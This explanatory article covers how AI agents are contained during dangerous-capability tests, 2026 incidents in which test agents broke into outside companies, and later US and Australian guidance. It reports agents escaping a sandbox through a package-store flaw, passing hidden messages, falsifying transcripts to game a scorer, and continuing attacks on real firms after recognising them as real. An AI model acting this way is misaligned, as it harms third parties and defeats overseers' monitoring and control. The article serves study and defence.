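# Rules and standards for containing AI models during dangerous-capability tests

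## Dangerous-capability tests and the environments they run in

A dangerous-capability test checks whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a weapon. AI developers run these tests on their most advanced models, as do governments and a few independent organisations. To find out what a model can really do, testers have to give it working tools and often have to switch off the protections that are in place for ordinary users. The test environment then has to isolate the model from the outside world, and the measures that do this are called containment. In 2026 containment failed several times, and models reached the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests.

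Carter Musheno calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm" in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 article from the Washington think tank CSIS. A model that explains uranium enrichment does not weaken the constraint for most people, because they still lack centrifuges. On this view, a test has to specify an outcome and an actor (a novice, a trained expert, a state) and measure what the model adds to the tools the actor already has. Sometimes the actor is the model itself, working as an agent, meaning that it has software and tools that let it take a series of actions towards a goal on its own.

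Developers do much of the testing themselves, often before releasing the model. Outside evaluators, organisations other than the developer that design, host or run tests, include the research groups METR and Apollo Research. Government testing bodies include the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), which works by voluntary agreement with developers, and the United States' Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the federal standards agency NIST. AISI reported in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* that it had helped CAISSI (then called CAISI), METR and Apollo adopt its open-source isolation software. Many tests therefore rely on that software's defaults for protection, and a flaw in it would presumably expose many of them.

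A model on public release refuses many harmful requests, and filters catch others. In a test of ability those protections get in the way, because a refusal scores zero whether or not the model could have done the task, and a criminal who found a way round the refusals would have the full ability to hand. Testers therefore often work with reduced safeguards, a condition in which they weaken or remove refusals, filters or other protections. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, wrote its November 2026 guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, partly for this case. CISA, the US cyber security agency, likewise described joint federal guidance of October 2026 as aimed particularly at unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. (SI stands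 for super intelligence, the term that US federal agencies now use for AI in official documents.)

### One cyber test from task to score

AISI uses a simulated corporate network it built, called The Last Ones, to measure whether a model can complete an entire attack. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI published results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US developer Anthropic, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

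The test environment is the set of computers, networks, accounts and data that the agent can reach during the test. The harness is the software that gives the agent its task and tools, runs it, restricts it and records what it does. AISI's harness, Inspect, works in a loop. The model receives the task and issues a command, such as one to scan the network for open machines. Inspect runs the command inside the environment and returns the output to the model, which then issues the next command. The model itself runs outside the isolated environment, and Inspect sends only the commands in.

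The loop can run for a long time without a human in it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI paper that draws on the same cyber range, describes attempts that each have a budget of 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text a model reads and writes. When the record grows too long for the model to hold, the harness replaces the earlier turns with a summary the model has written. The agent learns whether it has finished the whole task, but gets no hints about partial progress.

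Evaluators score each attempt by counting how many of the attack's 32 milestones the model completes. Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The Decoder reported in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10. Shorter cyber tests are simpler to grade. In a capture-the-flag task, the evaluator hides a "flag" in a vulnerable system, and the agent proves it has broken in by returning the flag. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks of this kind.

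How much these scores mean depends on the test set-up. McFadyen and colleagues ran and reanalysed tests of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. On several of these, including the cyber benchmarks, performance kept improving well beyond the token budgets that published evaluations normally allow. Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did. A low score on a tight budget may therefore only show that the agent ran out of tokens, and AISI expected Mythos Preview to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. The Last Ones is also easier than a real company's network because nobody defends it and the agent is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. Evaluators who want accurate results thus have reason to allow longer runs, add better tools and build more realistic targets. All of these changes make containment harder, and realism in particular conflicts with isolation.

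### The layers that contain a test

ASD uses the word "harness" in two senses. In its testing guidance, the word means the controls, monitoring and infrastructure that constrain and observe an agent. In separate advice, it means the planning, tool use and output checking that make a model effective. In a test, the same software usually does both jobs, so a mistake in its settings can give the agent a power that nobody intended. Containment also relies on six layers that an operator can set separately.

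Containment starts with instructions on scope, which specify which machines are targets and which are out of bounds. These can guide a cooperative agent, but they cannot stop one that misreads them or finds a shorter route to its goal outside the limits. ASD warns testers against relying solely on prompts or on the model's built-in safeguards. A written scope is still useful if something goes wrong, because without one it is hard to establish that the agent went out of bounds.

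Permissions and credentials determine what the agent may open or change. They can limit the damage if an agent acts outside its task, but they cannot control how it uses access it has been given or a password it finds. The US agencies recommend "least privilege", meaning access only to what the task requires. ASD adds that credentials should be short-lived and quick to revoke.

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching the machine or network around it. It can confine an agent's commands to a machine that the operator is willing to lose, but it cannot contain an agent that finds a flaw in the sandbox itself. AISI's toolkit supports containers, which share the core of the host's operating system, and full virtual machines, which run their own. AISI recommends virtual machines for high-risk tests. The harness runs outside the sandbox and sends commands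 into it. AISI acknowledges that a sandboxed agent might in future try to attack the harness through this connection, and it already runs tests in which the task is to escape from the sandbox. According to AISI's *Sandboxing*, a page of the Inspect manual, the model's tool calls execute in the main evaluation process, and the work they trigger, such as shell commands, needs a sandbox. Someone who forgets to sandbox this work when writing a new tool could leave the agent's code running alongside the harness.

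Operators usually limit network access with an allowlist, a list of the only destinations an agent may contact. But any permitted connection, even one to a software repository or an update service, can become a way out, as the security consultancy FRSecure points out in *The Hugging Face AI Incident Situation*. Under the federal guidance, permitted traffic should therefore pass through a monitored gateway.

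The label on a network setting can also be misleading. *Hardening high risk evals*, a manual page for METR's testing software, describes a setting that gives a test access to every domain on the internet while keeping it at the "strict" level of isolation. A separate switch controls web search that runs on the model provider's servers. In *Sandbox network isolation*, METR warns that one sandbox provider's guarantees do not carry over to another, and tells users to verify isolation before relying on it.

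Monitoring can show that an agent has exceeded its limits, but it cannot by itself prevent the agent from doing so. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a law firm's account of the federal guidance, lists four places to monitor: the model, the harness, the host machine and the network. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

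Stopping the run can end the agent's activity, but it cannot undo what the agent has already done elsewhere. Participants at the same workshop noted that an agent with many tools and connected services may carry on after the operator has isolated a single host, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. In a TechRadar opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues that killing a process achieves little while its access tokens remain valid. He has a product to sell in this area, but the point seems right. ASD wants operators to test their emergency shutdown before they need it.

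Every layer has a gap, so the standard advice is to overlap them, which ASD (2026) recommended for agents in July. But overlap only helps if the layers fail independently. A sandbox, an allowlist and a monitor that all depend on one badly configured machine may well fail together.

### Weight security, public safeguards and biology

Many rules that look like containment rules are about weight security, which protects a model's stored parameters, or weights, from theft or copying. Anyone who wants to run a copy of the model needs these weights, and the typical adversary is a person trying to break in. Containment deals with a running agent that might get out of its test environment. A developer could protect its weights well and still let an agent under test reach the internet. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI,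 shows how easily discussion of outside testing settles on theft. It presents secure access for evaluators as protection against stolen intellectual property, manipulation of models and their use as weapons by adversaries. Weight security and containment overlap when an agent copies its own weights out of the developer's systems. Under the federal guidance, operators should pay particular attention to channels that would allow this.

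Safeguards for public users, such as refusals, filters and account checks, restrict what customers can get from a released model. A rule that requires strong safeguards at release may do nothing to contain a model during a test months earlier, when those safeguards were switched off.

Tests of biological and chemical knowledge often only require the model to answer questions, and the hazard is the information in its answers. A sandbox doesn't help once a workable protocol for a pathogen is on an evaluator's screen, so containment depends on who may read the protocol, where it is stored and how much of it is published. Other tests put people in a laboratory, where the ordinary precautions for handling biological materials apply. CSIS cites one study of each kind. In the first, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared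 with people who had only the internet. In the second, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the multi-step work.

The 2026 government guidance barely addresses these questions. ASD's guidance covers tests of cyber capability and of AI for cyber defence. The US document covers agents more generally, and its examples of incidents include unauthorised control of physical machinery and unauthorised payments, according to the National Law Review. It would probably cover an agent that misused a laboratory robot. Because its definition requires an action that nobody instructed, it would not cover a model that gave a dangerous answer at a tester's request.

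### Four kinds of instrument

The rules on containment differ a good deal in how binding they are. The US and Australian documents are both guidance, which is advice from a public body with no direct penalty for ignoring it. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the US practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, which would indirectly give them some legal weight.

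A company commitment is a developer's public promise, usually made in its safety framework. This is a published policy on which capabilities the developer tests for and what protections each capability level requires. The developer can change the promise, and unless a law or contract makes it binding, breaking it mostly damages the developer's reputation.

A developer and an outside evaluator can agree by contract who secures the test environment, who has to report a failure and who pays for it. A company whose server an agent breaks into is normally not a party to that contract. Even between the parties, the terms may be weak. ExecutiveGov reports that the NIST workshop identified a need for stronger provisions on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities.

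A law with penalties binds companies whether or not they agree to it, and Australia has begun planning one. On 10 November 2026 its government announced plans for mandatory protections with a new regulator and "significant penalties", according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Companies would have to report incidents rapidly, allow independent evaluation of their models and publish safety frameworks, which have so far been voluntary. There is not yet a draft bill, a starting date or a threshold for which companies the law would cover. The announcement's only reference to containment is "security controls across all stages of development and deployment". ASD's voluntary guidance, published two days later, covers credentials and shutdown drills.

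## Where containment failed in 2026

In 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into the systems of outside organisations during tests of the models' cyber abilities. The largest case began in an environment that OpenAI ran and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Anthropic, Google and Meta cases began in environments that Irregular, a testing firm based in Tel Aviv, ran for those developers. Agents in those environments had unintended internet access.

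### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must build a working attack on a piece of vulnerable software. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards in July 2026, according to a technical report it published the following month. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers commercially, took part in the break-in with a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and did not plan to release. The research model did most of the work, and Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of an outside investigation, put Sol's share at roughly 5% of the activity.

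The agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they could install software from an internal package store, which OpenAI hosted so that agents would not need to contact public sites. The store had a previously unknown flaw, and from 8 July agents used it to reach the internet. They then found credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the public web, and combined these with weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained administrator-level access to one cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that agents had also entered four accounts on four other services during the incident.

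Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself through AI-assisted monitoring, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The company reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, found no tampering with public models, and informed law enforcement. It knew that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used. Staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. Staff then switched to a model they could run on their own machines. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

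OpenAI did not yet know that it was the source of the attack. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert led its staff to agents attacking OpenAI's own research infrastructure. On 20 July they found credentials in the agents' files that matched ones Hugging Face had lost. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July, 13 days after the July breakout began. According to OpenAI, the activity that triggered the alert was not part of the Hugging Face attack. Without that alert, the company might have taken much longer to discover its role in the attack.

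OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene, which were the main focus of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the package store to pass messages to each other. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the store went down under the agents' traffic, and responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

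The 27 June decision seems the worse of the two, because OpenAI staff had seen agents acting well outside their task and let them continue. By 5 July, the company was at least treating the matter as a security incident. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time how significant the messages were.

### What the outside investigators found

Two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each a single run of a model, and all were supposed to be isolated from each other. A small minority found an improvised message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages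 and files on it. About 700 of them went on to join the attack on Hugging Face.

Many of those that did had an impossible task. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. When agents could not succeed honestly, they looked for a way to cheat and shared what they learned with each other.

Accounts differ on why the agents targeted Hugging Face. OpenAI first said they wanted test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce correct answers, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues' explanation is probably more accurate, because they had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models'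 written reasoning.

The investigators and OpenAI agreed the scope of the investigation in advance, excluding the state of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its response. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

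### What had already happened in training

Some of the behaviour seen in the July attack, which happened during tests, had first appeared in training runs. In May, agents in training were blocked from files that their tasks required and began leaving notes for each other in the package store. By 26 May, agents had found a way to the internet through the store. On the same day, agents in another research workload used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July attack.

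However, the research model behind the July attack was in training during this period. OpenAI's review of one of the model's training runs found that agents increasingly probed parts of the system outside their task. Training sometimes rewarded solutions they reached this way, which makes a model more likely to do the same again. A containment rule that applied only to tests would not have covered any of this.

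### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. The review began on 23 July. Staff saw worrying transcripts the same day and stopped all cyber tests. By the next day they had identified six runs in which Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the organisations on 27 July, and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July.

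That was fast once anyone looked, but the earliest incident dated from April. Nobody at Anthropic, Irregular or the two organisations Anthropic was able to reach had noticed in the roughly three months since.

All six runs were capture-the-flag tasks. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but this was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The models ran without the usual filters and monitoring but kept their safety training.

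Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious breach, in four of the six runs. The fictional company it was targeting happened to share a name with a real website. When Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, it found the real company online and attacked it instead. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

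In the last breach, an unreleased research model could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's web application. Anthropic has since reported a fourth incident, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

### The fault in Irregular's environments

The breach that began with the company name happened in a test of whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers believed the name was fictional, and an initial check missed a little-known real domain. The instructions gave the internal addresses where the model should find its target. In the vast majority of runs the model stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful it went to the real domain, which it could reach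 because internet access was on.

Several developers had used the scenario. In May, Google's Gemini models entered the systems of three companies. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that in one case Gemini guessed a password for a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. In the others, it found credentials in public repositories. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, writes that Gemini reportedly took no information.

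Google confirmed all this on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Irregular says it told every affected developer in late July, so Google had apparently known for about seven weeks. Google notified the authorities but saw no need for a public announcement because, ETV Bharat reports, it believed its safety checks had worked as intended, even though Gemini had got into three companies' systems.

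Meta's case also became public through the press. In early August, the company confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a security vulnerability after Irregular inadvertently gave it internet access. CNN, quoted by Willison (2026), identified the model as Muse Spark and the victim as another company. Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Anthropic, by contrast, wrote that it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own.

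OpenAI also had an incident in Irregular's environment, separate from the Hugging Face attack. Some press reports have conflated the two. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* states that every incident revealed so far involved Irregular, but the Hugging Face attack did not. The Record treats the two as separate, and also distinguishes them from an incident at the UK's AISI, where the environment allowed internet access.

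Adding up the victims could also count some of them twice, because Anthropic's three organisations and Google's three companies may overlap. Irregular says that models from a few of its customers were involved in the incident with the shared name.

Irregular describes the later disclosures as the same underlying issue, which it traces to a single scenario. This does not quite fit Anthropic's account, in which each of its three incidents arose in a different scenario. Irregular's description fits the company-name case, which its post concentrates on. The PyPI upload and the scan of 9,000 targets shared the open internet connection with that case, but not the company name.

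### Causes

Most of the cases had more than one cause, so they appear in several rows of this table.

| Cause | Cases | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An environment believed offline was online | Anthropic, Google, Meta and one OpenAI case, all at Irregular | Internet access was on by mistake. Anthropic says that careful checks of every internet path before the tests would have helped to reveal it. |
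| An unknown software flaw in an internal boundary | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Agents could reach a shared internal service, and a flaw in that service gave them a route to the internet. |
| Unclear scope | Anthropic's three incidents; Google's company-name case | Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where to look for the flag. In the company-name cases, a real company had the fictional target's name. |
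| Missing live monitoring | Anthropic's three incidents; OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic had no real-time monitoring that caught the breaches. OpenAI had alerts, but its monitoring of models' written reasoning did not adequately cover research tests. |

Monitoring a cyber test is hard because the agent is supposed to behave like an attacker, so an ordinary security monitor flags nearly everything it does. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. This reasonably explains why people missed them, but the low rate is not very reassuring because Irregular typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. At a rate close to 1 in 10,000, it should expect a breach every few releases.

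OpenAI estimates in hindsight that its current monitor of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. An alert also has to lead to action. On 19 July, responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC, more than five hours after the alert at 12:03. During that time, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including keys for its security tools.

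In both the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, agents tended to look outside the test environment when they were stuck, a factor the table leaves out. OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks, and in two of Anthropic's three incidents Claude first had trouble reaching its simulated target. Checking that a task is solvable may well help contain agents as well as make scores accurate.

### Configuration error or model behaviour

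The companies involved in the Irregular cases have mostly described them as mistakes in the set-up. Irregular said that there had been no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Google said that Gemini had not acted against its training. Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (Alignment is the degree to which a model behaves as its developers intend.)

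This account correctly explains how those models reached the internet: the connection was open and they used it. It does not explain the Hugging Face incident, where agents had to defeat a control that OpenAI had put in place to stop them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". CyberScoop took OpenAI's report to mean that alignment had failed as much as security had.

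Even in the Irregular cases, an open connection does not explain what the models did after using it. Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real in all four runs, but continued the attack each time. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. The unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Google says that Gemini stopped too. ETV Bharat's contrast between Gemini and a Claude that did not stop is therefore only partly true.

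Anthropic's defence is that Claude had been told there was no internet, that cyber tests often contain realistic details, and that a capture-the-flag task is an instruction to attack something. This seems reasonable for the early part of each run, but it is much less convincing for Opus 4.7 after it had recognised a real company. Anthropic accepts that Mythos 5 fell short. The model had tried to get a phone number, and then the money to pay for one, to open the account it needed for its upload. Anthropic also warns against reading too much into the newest model's better conduct, since these were three separate incidents and not a controlled comparison.

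Irregular argues that the company-name incident shows nothing notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour, because the real site was poorly secured and most frontier models could have broken in. This addresses capability, but it is a weak argument about behaviour, because most runs of the same scenario had the same internet connection and stayed inside the simulation.

The Hugging Face agents are harder to excuse because, as Wijk and colleagues found, they joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside the scope of their tasks. Agents also researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators assessed contained small falsifications. These were almost always aimed at the automatic scorer, and Greenblatt writes that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity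 on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot".

In follow-up experiments, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the harness and instructions that its ordinary users get, and found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. These are the company's own preliminary results. If they hold up, the set-up strongly affects how a model behaves, and it makes little sense to treat configuration and behaviour as rival explanations. Testers who remove protections to measure a model's full ability may also make it more likely to go beyond its task when only the test environment can stop it.

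The distinction still matters for deciding what to require of testers. Checking every route to the internet before each run would probably have prevented the Irregular cases. The same check would have done little at OpenAI, which already knew agents could reach the package store but did not know about the flaw. Preventing that attack required a second barrier that did not depend on the store, or someone willing to stop the tests on 27 June. Irregular thinks better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents like its own, but that this may stop being true as models become stronger.

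## US and Australian guidance on running a test environment

On 16 October 2026, three months after the attack on Hugging Face, the US agencies NIST (through CAISSI), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that run highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision, and say it may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

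In May 2026 the NSA, CISA, ASD and the cyber security authorities of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published a guide to adopting agentic AI, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). The National Law Review therefore isn't quite right to call the October practices the first government effort to advise on the risks of AI agents. The May guide was for anyone who designs, deploys or operates agents, while the October practices are specifically about training and testing. They would therefore apply to the training runs of May 2026 in which OpenAI's agents first reached the internet.

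The practices follow five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Much of the content is ordinary cyber security from NIST's existing guides. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the practices also draw on CAISSI's experience of testing models. The newer idea is that the AI system itself may cause the incident.

### Control incidents and near-misses

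NIST, NSA and CISA define an SI control incident as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions". These actions must "compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" that the operator imposed "to define the intended task scope or to ensure human oversight". An incident can happen during development, testing or use, and it counts even if it affects no one outside.

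An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. The agencies count actions that an attacker brings about as instructed, so they do not treat them as "the primary cause of an SI control incident". For example, an attacker might plant instructions in something the agent reads (a prompt injection) or deliberately build a hidden trigger for bad behaviour into the model (a backdoor).

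An SI control near-miss is an occurrence that did not lead to a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". The agencies note that near-misses can reveal gaps in an operator's controls.

The older federal definition of a cybersecurity incident concerns harm to a system or its information, whereas a control incident is one that the AI system causes. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers without being told to. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment could cause a control incident without a security breach.

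The definition helps with the argument over the Irregular cases, which the companies mostly described as mistakes in the set-up. The agencies' examples of control incidents include "exploiting a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error", so an agent's actions can still count as a control incident when someone has left an internet connection open by mistake. It is harder to decide whether those actions were "uninstructed". Where a fictional target shared its name with a real company, a developer could argue that the model was instructed to attack a company of that name. However, the operator clearly meant the attack to stay inside the simulation, and the definition includes implicit policies. The attacks on real companies therefore seem better described as uninstructed, at least in the runs where the model recognised that its target was real.

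When the NSA (2026) announced the practices on 20 October, it used a looser description, in which agents take significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". The formal definition would include the agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal package store on 4 July, but it is unclear whether the looser one would, because the problem was still inside OpenAI at that point. An operator that relied on the press release might ignore internal incidents, which give it a chance to act before an outsider gets hurt.

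Excluding prompt injection also has a drawback, because the problem will persist. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reports that the Australian agency urges controls in the harness instead. Still, such an attack can be an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which NIST guidance has long covered. The exclusion mainly affects how an operator classifies and reports the event, and the environment has to contain the agent whether or not prompt injection is excluded.

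### Preparing a test

The first practice covers technical controls, which operators should design on the assumption that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". This standard is demanding because operators cannot rely on a weakness being hard to find.

The controls include least privilege, a strict allowlist where possible and a monitored gateway for any permitted traffic. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend single-use infrastructure where possible. The operator builds an environment for one run and then discards it, so an agent can't leave notes or tools there for the next agent. For the same reason, agents should be able to communicate with each other only through intended channels, whereas OpenAI's package store became an unintended one.

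The agent's instructions should state the scope of the task and any rules of engagement. Operators should also map and restrict persistence mechanisms, which are ways for an agent to keep running or resume after its run is supposed to end. Copying the model's weights and running a model where nobody monitors it get particular attention, because an agent that did either could keep operating where the operator couldn't shut it down.

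Operators should write a control policy that sets out the response to defined scenarios, and build infrastructure that enforces it automatically. They need a quick way to block, contain or terminate an agent. Before relying on the controls, they should have both people and AI systems try to break them, a process called red-teaming. An AI agent that looks for holes in a sandbox may find one. The agencies consider using AI systems for red-teaming acceptable only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems.

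The second practice is about people and organisation. Operators should decide in advance what counts as an incident or a near-miss and how to score its severity. They should also run drills and give outsiders a way to report that an agent has reached them. According to The Vanguard USA, they should also bring in independent auditors and evaluators to assess their controls, monitoring and incident detection.

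Before training, testing or deployment, the operator should carry out a structured risk assessment and proceed only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. The National Law Review notes that one assessment can cover many runs. This is sensible, because a testing firm may run thousands of simulations before a single release, but a false assumption in the assessment carries over to every run. Leadership approval also depends on what leaders understand, which was a problem at OpenAI in June.

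### Detecting an agent that has left its task

The third and fourth practices deal with monitoring. The operator first defines each agent's security boundary and permitted actions, to provide a baseline for judging its behaviour. The operator then monitors the model, harness, host machine and network, including the agent's written reasoning, actions and outputs. Some of this monitoring should happen in real time.

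The agencies also suggest planting canaries, items such as a fake password or a server with no legitimate use that an agent should not touch if it stays within its bounds. Canaries suit cyber tests, where ordinary alarms go off constantly, because even an agent allowed to attack its targets has no good reason to use a password from outside its environment.

Agents must not be able to reach or interfere with the monitors and logs. The operator should also red-team the monitors and treat the output they read as potentially containing an attack on them, because a monitor is often another AI model that could follow instructions hidden in the agent's text. The concern about access is realistic, since OpenAI's agents obtained keys for its security tools.

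Participants at NIST's May workshop pointed out that traditional monitoring of networks and user accounts may miss an agent's unauthorised actions. According to ExecutiveGov, their technical priorities include a record of the model's reasoning. But the model produces this record itself, and agents in the Hugging Face attack sometimes falsified theirs, so an operator needs network and host records to check it against.

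### Stopping an incident and restarting

Under practices five and six, on response, the operator has to stop the agent quickly but also keep enough evidence to explain what happened. It should preserve the model's weights, intermediate versions saved during training, the test environment and the logs, as far as an investigation requires. It should also keep records of actions that the controls blocked, even though those actions had no effect, because a series of blocked attempts may show what the agent was looking for.

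Logs should have time stamps and resist tampering. People should verify the key facts, and any AI model used to cross-check them should come from outside the family of the model under investigation. (A related model might share its blind spots, though this is a guess at the agencies' reasoning.)

During a shutdown, the operator should automatically stop the affected runs and pause similar agents. It should look for other agents that took part or got past the same control. Then it should revoke the credentials that agents accessed, rebuild compromised environments, and remove backdoors and hidden communication channels. The Vanguard USA reports that the shutdown policy should also cover control failures and monitors that go down or show signs of tampering. This rule is useful because the operator can stop an agent it can no longer monitor without first proving misconduct.

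Under these practices, OpenAI should not have let its test continue on 27 June without first pausing similar agents and removing their hidden channel.

The seventh practice sets conditions for restarting. The operator should:

- rebuild from verified copies of the model weights, harness code and settings
- patch or report the flaws that the agent exploited
- confirm that monitors, logs, allowlists, shutdown mechanisms and permissions all work
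- check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions against them
- write an after-action report and record who accepted the remaining risk (the practices call for a documented "recovery decision").

ExecutiveGov describes incidents as difficult to reproduce because AI systems can respond differently under similar conditions. An operator can replay the recorded commands, but the same agent may try something else in a new run. A replay also checks only the route the agent used last time. OpenAI's repaired package store would probably have passed a replay on 7 July, the day before agents got out through a different flaw. Expecting agents to keep finding flaws, as in the first practice, might have helped more.

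If the incident happened during training, the agencies add "training-safe recovery", which should neither reinforce the behaviour behind the incident nor make future incidents harder to detect. Training reinforces behaviour that earns a reward, so if the operator resumes training and penalises only the break-ins that its monitor catches, the model may learn to avoid the monitor and keep breaking in.

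The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took similar steps before the US practices appeared. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests after an incident of its own and resumed most testing around 1 October. By then it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

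### Reporting to outsiders, government and the public

Under the eighth practice, the operator notifies everyone whose systems its agents compromised or exploited, including third parties that were only a step on the way to the final target. The operator also shares timelines and transcripts with the affected organisations' responders. Developers, testing firms and infrastructure providers should share lessons with each other. In the Irregular cases, several developers had used the same scenario, so a warning from the first to notice the problem could have protected the others' tests.

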